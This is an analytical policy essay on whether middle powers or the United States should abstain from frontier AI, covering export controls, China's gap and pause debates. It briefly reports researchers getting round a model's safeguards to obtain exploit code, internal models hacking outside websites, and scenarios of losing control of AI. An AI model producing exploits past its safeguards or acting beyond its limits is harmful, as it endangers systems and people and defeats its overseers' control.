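Even a complete block on DeepSeek's website would not have kept its AI out of Italy, because the company had published the weights of its leading models. A hosted model, by contrast, runs on the provider's computers, so every question and answer has to cross the network, and a state has a chance to interfere each time somebody uses the service. The state can block the service like a website or press the provider to refuse local users.

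Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can use it offline, where no border filter can detect what they do with it. At a common level of compression, a model takes up about half a gigabyte for every billion parameters. A model with 30 billion parameters would take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick, and can run on a good laptop, but one with a trillion parameters would take up about 500 gigabytes and need a server with several specialised chips.

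A government would therefore find the largest open-weight models easier to control than the small ones, because it could inspect the companies and data centres able to run them and restrict imports of the chips. Small models can run on laptops, which are too numerous to inspect. Keeping them out would require something like North Korea's control over what each device can open, because a single smuggled file could be copied across the whole country with no loss of quality. Downloaded models do become dated, however. If a state could stop new files from entering for two years, the newest models available to its people would be two years old.

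AI is also now built into other products, such as search engines and office software, often at the same internet address as their other features. A filter that checks only the address cannot distinguish an AI request from an ordinary search, so officials would have to block the whole product or let the AI through. China faced a similar choice in January 2013, when it blocked GitHub. Chinese programmers depended on the site and protested, and access returned within days.

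### Censorship and doing without

The Chinese, Russian and Iranian governments built these systems mainly to control information and politics, and they wanted their people to use search engines, shops and messaging apps under domestic control. A state that gave up AI altogether would have to block foreign chatbots and offer nothing in their place. Many more people would have a reason to get around the block, so the share who regularly paid to bypass the Great Firewall, 3%, is probably a poor guide to how many would evade a ban on AI.

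North Korea is the only one of the four countries where most people have no access to the internet. The economic harm this does cannot be separated from the harm done by sanctions, poverty and isolation from trade.

A ban limited to frontier AI would be closer to the Chinese precedent. If people could still use older or weaker models that the government had approved, most might not bother to look for better ones. Those who did look would probably include many of the programmers and scientists for whom the newest models are most useful.

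## What does abstaining cost a country that must rely on others' AI?

A government that gave up developing frontier AI would probably still let its people use foreign models. Abstaining in this way could leave a middle power without the income it might have earned from developing AI, dependent on foreign suppliers, and exposed to harms from AI that it did not build and cannot stop. A country that tried to reach the frontier and failed would face much the same dependence and exposure, so only part of either would result from abstaining.

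### Lost income

In the optimistic case presented by the research organisation Forethought, countries without a frontier developer could still earn a great deal from AI. Producers of general-purpose technologies, which many industries use, often keep only a small share of the gains. A company that uses AI also needs factories, skilled staff, suppliers and a trusted brand, and most of these are outside the United States. These workers and businesses should receive much of the gain, especially if several AI companies compete on price.

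How much of AI's economic benefit users keep depends on their alternatives. Suppose the best closed model saves a manufacturer €10 million a year and a free open-weight model saves it €8 million. The closed model's supplier can charge at most €2 million a year before the manufacturer is better off switching. Without an alternative, the supplier could charge almost the full €10 million. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium".

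The economist Caffarra (2026) replies in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that suppliers will take most of the value. The essay attacks Anton Leicht's proposal to combine American models with Europe's industrial data and expertise. Leicht, who writes about AI and geopolitics, expects the two sides to need each other too much for either to exploit the other. Caffarra answers that whoever controls the combined system will set the terms, and that Europe has already lost this contest in cloud computing.

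Lock-in would let the supplier charge more. If the manufacturer had built its production line around the closed model, and switching would cost it the equivalent of €3 million a year, the supplier could charge €5 million instead of €2 million. The manufacturer would still keep half the saving, but it would keep less if the open-weight model fell behind.

An abstaining country loses income, but it also saves the money it would have spent on frontier AI. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading compute cluster from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. They also think these high fixed costs will leave only a few sellers, which supports Caffarra's worry about prices. But a middle power that spent the money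 might still not become one of those sellers. The lost income is probably small as long as open-weight models stay within months of the frontier.

### The export order of June 2026

Dependence does little harm until the supplier, or the supplier's government, withdraws the service, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April and limited it to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while the public got Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

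Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Another law firm, HSF Kramer, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

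The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic investigated and found that several weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from China. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

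The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that particular exports need a licence. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

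Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence had never supported a licence requirement for every foreigner regardless of country. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

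On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all were American. Fable 5 stayed offline. Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners.

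The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for research. The published commitments do not guarantee foreign customers continued access.

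### How allied governments reacted

The order cut off some allies just as they were gaining access. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days. Britain spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

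Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on one supplier and urged countries to "build out and diversify", though he did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). At the G7 summit in Evian that week, President Emmanuel Macron of France discussed with other leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" abroad might get the most advanced models (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France called for European control over AI, as did Geert Wilders in the Netherlands (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

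The direct harm was probably modest. TNW reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers suddenly lost a tool they had built into their work, but Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The shutdown also affected powerful American users, including the National Security Agency, who had strong reasons to want it reversed. That gave foreign users some protection, which they may not have next time. HSF Kramer noticed that during the dispute Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could obey a future order by cutting off only foreigners.

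Foreign customers have some influence over the companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). But the government cut off access in June, and Anthropic was already trying to restore it.

A company can also withhold a model without an export order. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it, although comparable American organisations had access. This was the first major model the institute had missed, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 the same week. Anthropic gave no public reason. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days before, so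 this may have been an isolated decision.

Buyers of foreign AI face other risks even if they never lose access. Abecassis and colleagues mention worse terms of trade, misuse of the data customers send, and values that foreign developers build into their models. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. According to Chatham House, this is a growing concern even among allies.

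### Harms from other countries' AI

A middle power cannot escape the dangers of frontier AI by declining to build it. Cyberattacks are the clearest example because they cross borders easily. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the anxiety such advances have caused among middle powers, and draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that these countries are stronger when they work together.

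A domestic frontier developer could help defenders find flaws before attackers do, although it would not stop foreign attackers. An abstaining country has to get that help from abroad. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the June order because it hampered this kind of defensive work. Exposure to attack can make a country more dependent on foreign tools, and that dependence can leave it more exposed if a foreign government withholds the best ones while attackers use open-weight models.

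### If AI capability decides power

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes a much more extreme form of exposure. It assumes that countries fail to agree on limits and that AI takes over the main steps of AI research. One quantity then drives every other strategic capability: how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The leader can use its AI to widen its advantage and eventually turn that advantage into overwhelming military power. Superpowers that expect this will race to build superintelligence, and the race can end in three ways:

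- One superpower wins and permanently dominates the world.
- A superpower that expects to lose attacks its rival's AI programme while it still can, which starts a major war.
- The developers lose control of their AI, which leads to human extinction or another catastrophe.

Middle powers can do little in this model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by withholding supplies, but only for the few years the superpowers would need to build their own supply chains. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would be hard to specify what would trigger their use, and these states would have no smaller response to show that they were serious.

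The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, is for a middle power to ally with one superpower and hope it wins. For this to work, the patron must finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a war and then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty. If each of these had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the wager would succeed only 24% of the time.

All this depends on the assumption that AI capability overwhelmingly decides power. Suppose two countries improve their AI in the same way, with one six months behind. The follower reaches each level six months after the leader, but the difference in ability on any given day can widen, because each month may bring more progress than the last. The leader would have to turn that difference into military dominance before the follower caught up, and weapons take factories, materials and testing as well as good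 designs. Distillation could let the follower catch up sooner. But a cyberattack on the follower's data centres would need no factories, so a lead of a few months might be enough.

According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some governments will see AI as a winner-take-all contest, while others will see it as an ordinary technological race, in which countries compete for economic and strategic reasons. This disagreement is dangerous because a government that sees an ordinary race may not anticipate how far a frightened rival will go.

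If the model is right, a middle power loses little by abstaining, since it had almost no chance of winning the race. It also loses little if AI is an ordinary technology that it can buy. It loses most in the intermediate case, where good models are valuable and foreign governments restrict access to them, but a determined group of middle powers could still build its own models.

### Whether a middle power can stay neutral

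*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) leaves open what the superpowers are racing for. They might want military superiority, a dominant share of the market, or allies who depend on their technology. Leicht thinks their choice will depend partly on how useful AI is in war, how far the best models stay ahead of freely available ones, and whether American-controlled chips remain scarce.

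If both superpowers treat AI as a military asset, they will share their best models only with a trusted circle. A middle power would then have to pick a patron, give it strong reasons not to cut off access, and show that it can protect secrets. Neutral countries would be left with older models. If both superpowers treat AI more like oil, they will want to sell it. A middle power would then need only enough income to buy it, and could deal with both sides, much as India has tried to do in recent years.

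Middle powers would be in the hardest position if the United States restricted its best models while China spread cheaper ones to win customers and allies. Siding with the United States would be expensive, but a country that chose China to save money might later need the restricted models for its security.

Events in 2026 have come closest to this split. Washington restricted its leading models, but only for weeks, and Chinese companies kept publishing open weights. Neutrality is still possible because the restrictions did not last and the open-weight models were not far behind the restricted ones. It would become much harder if restrictions lasted or the open-weight models fell further behind.

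### Buying, aligning and hedging

Buying access is the cheapest strategy, and most countries already do it. But customers can lose the service even if they are willing to pay, as happened under the June order. Open-weight models partly reduce this risk because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. However, Abecassis and colleagues warn that licences can restrict their use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military purposes, and that security agencies may stop developers from publishing the most capable models.

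A country can seek better terms by allying closely with one superpower. The United Arab Emirates has used its money, energy and location to secure American models and data-centre investment. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), Chatham House advises allies to get such terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them. The paper lists alliance as one of four routes to "sovereign AI", a country's ability to develop and use AI in line with its own interests. The other three are specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing resources with other countries, and hedging among several suppliers.

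The June order is a hard test for alignment because it covered foreigners of every nationality, and even Britain could not get an exemption. A written guarantee might make the United States more reluctant to cut off an ally, but American companies would still have to obey an export order.

A country that hedged by using several suppliers would have fared better in June, losing Fable 5 but keeping its other suppliers. Japan hedges by using Nvidia chips and American cloud services while also investing in Japanese-language models for its government. Chatham House cautions that hedging takes considerable expertise and can make every supplier's government suspicious. Hedging also gives little protection if the United States restricts all its leading developers at once, as it began to do when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The best remaining alternatives would then be mostly Chinese.

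Some governments also pay for domestic models. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is less than the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2026. A national model can still be worth having for defence or sensitive government services, where a reliable older system may be better than a newer one that another country can withdraw. A country could build such models and still abstain from frontier AI.

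### A joint developer

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers, which they call bridge powers, could reach the frontier together. They reason that the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of running it, does not grow with the number of users, so countries that share one training programme avoid paying for the same work several times. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Each would be large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

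Keeping up would be harder than training one good model. Even if each chip were as powerful as two H100s, 500,000 chips would provide only about 6% of the world capacity that Stanford HAI reported in 2026, and that capacity is growing fast. American companies would also supply most of the chips, so the United States could restrict them. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that members would need to invest much more and could not remove every foreign dependency at once.

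Their evidence on talent is weaker than it appears. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that includes people who left years ago for American companies and may not want to return. Governments would also have to agree on sites, budgets and control. Europe managed this with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN, but neither had to keep pace with a field that changes every few months.

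A frontier AI developer run jointly by several countries would reduce their dependence on others if it succeeded, but those countries would no longer be abstaining. It would also add another competitor at the frontier, which is a drawback if the main danger is the race itself.

### Leverage through the supply chain

A country can abstain from frontier development and still make itself hard to cut off. Winter-Levy thinks controlling a choke point is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable when AI progress is fast and the best models are far ahead of the alternatives. Forethought advises middle powers to trade their chips, equipment and diplomatic support for guaranteed access to American models instead of developing frontier AI themselves. They would get this access on equal commercial terms, with comparable access for their armed forces.

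Under the plan, middle powers would also host data centres, use AI widely and buy large stakes in the leading companies. If the United States still refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits this is far outside mainstream politics today. Later, allies might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

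A threat gives a country leverage only if the other side believes it. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines to bargain with, yet it lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. Withholding those machines from American customers would hurt one of its own largest companies and risk a quarrel with the country that guarantees its defence. Middle powers without a choke point have less to threaten with. Hosting data centres would not have helped them in June, because the order applied to people by nationality, wherever the computers were.

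As a fallback, Forethought proposes that the United States build any superintelligence so that it refuses to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow far richer than its allies but could not conquer them. The main objection, which Forethought itself raises, is that the restriction would bind only if no later government could retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, so Americans would have to hand it lasting military and political power. Allies would also find it very hard to check that nobody had kept a way around the restriction.

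### Joint pressure for a ban

Middle powers could instead use their combined influence to demand that nobody build superintelligence. Forethought thinks they should ask for a pause if the United States seems close to global dominance. It also thinks the country might refuse, because it would give up a great deal by stopping if it thought the risk of losing control was low.

A coalition could back the demand with restrictions on chips and equipment, limits on AI imports and, eventually, wider sanctions. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* finds that middle powers are weak when they act alone, and a coalition would avoid some of that weakness. Brookings concludes more modestly that middle powers can preserve some technological choice if they work together. Any coalition would be fragile at first, because the United States could offer individual members better access or threaten them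 with tariffs. The first countries to join would take the greatest risk, since they would join when the coalition had the least power to protect them.

Access deals, domestic models and control of choke points can make a country less dependent, but they do not make a war between superpowers or a loss of control over AI less likely. A ban could reduce both dangers if the superpowers accepted it. Middle powers that fear interruptions to their AI service have reason to buy from several suppliers, while those that fear superintelligence have more reason to risk joining a ban early.

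## What happens to the AI race if the leading country stops?

When a middle power abstains, the companies at the frontier carry on as before. If the United States abstained, the companies that build the world's strongest models would have to stop. The usual objection is that China would take their place. It rests on four premises, and all of them have to be true:

1. China is a serious rival in frontier AI.
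2. China would continue if the United States stopped.
3. China would catch up with the best American models and then pass them.
4. The world would be worse off than if the United States had kept going.

### Who makes the argument

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't. He said the same day that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He also said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

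Mateusz's essay for the research group Convergence Analysis collects earlier versions of the argument. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the Senate that slowing American industry could let China or somebody else move faster. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* went further, arguing that powerful enough AI could give the United States and its allies a decisive military advantage.

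Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants AI development to slow down, but not in the United States alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should pause only if the pause was global and included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought the attempt worth making. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he also wants any freeze to be verifiable.

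Anthropic had already applied this reasoning to itself when it dropped the unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February 2026. When a company stops alone, as when a country does, its competitors keep going, and the least careful of them may end up in front. Anthropic still takes smaller steps by itself. According to AsiaOne, the company recently announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

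Many campaigners complain that the argument is against a proposal they have not made. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a US-China agreement repeatedly explains it to an opponent who mistakes it for a unilateral pause. The supporter points out that PauseAI, a leading campaign group, mainly wants a treaty that China would also sign. The unilateral case is still worth examining, because PauseAI has also said that individual countries should act now, and the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would bind the United States whatever China did.

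### China's aims

Few people doubt that China is a serious rival. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones whose ranking keeps changing. If one Chinese company failed, others could replace it.

It is harder to know how far China would go alone. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI that improves factories, hospitals and public services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly everything people can. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about general intelligence, however. Mateusz came to a similar view of the Communist Party in early 2025, and warned that a US crash programme to win the race might provoke China into starting one.

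Chinese companies would probably keep improving their models for some time, because they would still have commercial reasons to do so, especially if their American competitors stopped improving theirs. It is much less certain that the Chinese government would let them continue to superintelligence.

Whether a Chinese lead would be worse depends on which danger matters most. If the main danger is what a government might do with very powerful AI, it matters a great deal which government has it first. If developers are likely to lose control of such a system, their nationality matters less than how carefully they work and how much time they have. Someone who fears both would have to compare a more careful American developer under time pressure with a Chinese developer that no longer had a rival to beat.

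### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from a few weeks to more than a year. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

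Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, may be closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that they had lagged behind the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 cast doubt on these estimates in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, while the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

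Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in some kinds of work but far behind it in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The two institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

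Some analysts report the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores, which makes it look smaller:

- Stanford HAI found the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
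- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, gave a figure of about 3% in October.

These percentages do not convert directly into months, because a three-point gap might take two weeks to close on an easy test and half a year on a hard one.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. Suppose a Chinese model released in July scores better than an American model from January but worse than one from March. The gap is six months if measured from the January model and four if measured from the March one. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

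The most recent estimate suggests the gap has widened again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. American companies had also released stronger models since Kimi K3. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for the lead, with a range of about four to nine. All these estimates compare released models, and the best unreleased American models may be further ahead.

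### China's compute

China has 9.9% of the world's AI compute, roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is about a seventh of the American total. That would be enough for several frontier training runs at once, but many developers and a very large number of users must share it. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and compute, and meaningfully lagged only in compute.

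Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, Chan noted. Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly, however. They supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025, in a market where Nvidia held at least 90% before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its smaller rival Cambricon planned 500,000. These chips are considerably weaker than Nvidia's best, so Chinese companies connect large numbers of them and use more electricity.

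This shortage hasn't stopped Chinese developers from following closely. It might matter more if they had to lead, because a leader has to run many experiments that fail, while a follower can concentrate on methods it knows have worked.

### How much China learns from American models

If Chinese companies make progress mainly by copying American models, they would slow down once there was nothing new to copy. The NSA, CISA and FBI made this accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

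According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies hid their identities by sending requests through resellers and grey-market proxy services. Some tried to obtain the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their final answers. The agencies concluded that distillation had made Chinese development much faster and cheaper. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted.

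Developers use trillions of tokens in a large model's basic training, so distillation with billions of tokens can't have replaced that stage. It could still be very valuable later in training, when a model learns to reason through problems and use software tools, because a few million good examples can make a large difference then.

Five months before the advisory, Chan had told Congress that distillation did not fully explain Chinese progress. He thought it could improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to original work by Chinese developers. DeepSeek, for example, had designed a more efficient way for models to process long texts, which other Chinese companies adopted. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft by distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, Just Security reported. China's embassy had dismissed a similar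 White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

Kimi K3's uneven test results offer some indirect evidence that Moonshot distilled American models. The Decoder suggested that the model's weakness in hacking fits this accusation. American companies try to stop their public models from helping with cyberattacks, so a developer that trained on those models' answers would gain little hacking skill from them. But Moonshot might instead have put less effort into hacking, and the test results can't show which explanation is right.

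Chinese developers also learn from published research and free software. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers could keep using the papers and programming tools they already have, though they would get fewer new ones from the United States. American laboratories, in turn, have adopted several techniques that Chinese companies pioneered, according to *America First*, an essay about whether the United States could slow AI progress by itself.

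The essay proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American models. If the share were high, the United States might be able to slow the whole field without a treaty. The essay describes this as speculation, and nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of the share. The evidence suggests that foreign models depend substantially on American ones, but Chinese companies do enough of their own research that their progress would be very unlikely to stop altogether.

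### How long catching up would take

The more Chinese developers depend on copying the United States, the longer they would take to catch up if it stopped. Suppose the United States has a lead of L months and freezes its best models. If Chinese developers keep their usual pace, they match those models after L months. If having no leader to copy slows them by a fraction f, they need L/(1 − f) months, because each month of work brings only 1 − f months of progress.

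| Fall in China's pace (f) | Months to catch up from 4 behind | From 7 behind | From 9 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 9.3 | 12 |
| 50% | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| 75% | 16 | 28 | 36 |
| 90% | 40 | 70 | 90 |

If the United States stops with a seven-month lead, a 25% fall in China's pace adds a little over two months to the time China needs to catch up. A 50% fall doubles the original seven months, and a 90% fall extends them to nearly six years. A unilateral halt would therefore delay China for years only if China's progress depends very heavily on American work, since moderate dependence would delay it by months.

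The calculation also shows that a halt could slow the world's progress even if China soon took the lead. Suppose American companies would otherwise have reached a dangerous level of ability in 12 months. China, starting seven months behind, would need 19 months at its usual pace, or 38 at half that pace. China would then be the first to reach the dangerous level, but at least seven months later than American companies would have.

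China's progress might slow by less than the loss of American models alone would suggest. Customers who wanted the newest AI would have to buy it from Chinese companies, which would then have more money for research and chips. Some American researchers might also move abroad. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt, warns that even a few who moved could make a large difference because so few people can advance the frontier. If these gains outweighed the losses, f would be negative and China would catch up in less than L months.

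### What exactly the leader stops

A government could stop new public releases, internal research or the growth of computing power. Each would affect China differently.

Without new releases, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil, while American companies could keep improving their own models in private. *America First* suggests that this could slow the spread of new abilities and preserve the American lead. But a ban on releases would do little about the dangers of the research itself. The models that hacked outside websites in July 2026 were internal, so a ban would not have prevented the hacks. Outsiders would also know less about what the companies had built.

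If American companies halted internal research, their frontier models would stop improving. But if they kept selling their existing models, Chinese developers could keep distilling them until they caught up. Chinese progress might hardly slow during that period, then slow sharply once developers had to make advances on their own. To slow it from the start, American companies would also have to withdraw their current models, which millions of people use for work.

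A freeze on new data centres would have the slowest effect, because American developers could still train better models on the chips they had. If China's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate at which world compute has grown, it would match the frozen American total in about 20 months. If it doubled each year, catching up would take almost three years. China's models would probably reach the American frontier well before its hardware matched America's, because they have already come close with far fewer chips.

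### Whether to spend the lead now or save it

People who worry about the same dangers disagree about whether a unilateral pause would help. The head of PauseAI's American organisation thinks it would make the world safer than no pause. She argues that if the United States stopped, other countries would no longer have its research to imitate and would take longer to make the same discoveries themselves. She also thinks there is a moral duty not to advance dangerous abilities, whatever others do.

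Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, believes that a country that paused early would waste its lead. He thinks a leader can spend time on safety as long as its rival is well behind. If the United States paused alone and China closed the gap, neither country would have much time to spare when AI became dangerous. Governments would then need to be far more worried about AI before they would agree to stop. Shulman compares this to nuclear weapons, where he supports treaties that reduce arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

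Another participant in the debate replied with three situations in which a pause would not make the race closer. China might slow down because it had depended on copying, pause too because it felt less pressure, or pull so far ahead that it had plenty of time for safety. Shulman accepted that all three were possible. He thought the loss of a leader would slow China somewhat, but the gap would still narrow and most of the slowing would come early, when extra time is less useful.

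The catch-up calculation partly supports both sides. A pause does delay the most dangerous systems, as PauseAI's advocate expects, but the lead usually disappears within a year or two, as Shulman fears. They differ mainly over how valuable time is now compared with later. Amodei's September essay partly supports waiting. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes researchers can learn a great deal from current models, which would make this a much better time to slow down.

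MIRI considers a halt by the leading country alone "most likely insufficient", because the second country would catch up and continue as before. It expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, whichever country builds it, so it considers a delay useful only if the delay leads to an agreement that also covers the other developers. Estimates of how quickly China would catch up cannot show whether it would respond to a pause by accepting such an agreement. Game-theoretic models of the race include that choice.

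A shorter pause could preserve some of the lead. A pause of p months shortens the lead by p(1 − f) months, where f is the fraction by which the follower slows down. With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop for three months and still be four months ahead if China kept its usual pace, or five and a half if China's pace halved. Anthropic has argued for tighter controls on chips and distillation so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a close race. A larger lead would also leave more time for safety work. But American companies may have to build more powerful models to keep the lead, which would bring the danger closer.

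Amodei thinks a global pause could give safety researchers an extra year or two. The United States could not pause that long alone without giving up its lead, unless China depended heavily on American models. To keep any of a seven-month lead, the United States would need China's pace to fall by more than 42% during a one-year pause, or by more than 71% during a two-year pause. Companies have paused on their own for much shorter periods. After the hacking incidents in July, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training their new models and largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress.

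## When is it in a state's own interest to stop while its rival continues?

China's behaviour was fixed in the catch-up calculations, but each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Some researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of such choices, to argue that a race to superintelligence is inevitable, and others have used it to argue that stopping is rational. Much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a state should stop if its rival also stops with whether it should stop if its rival continues.

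### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

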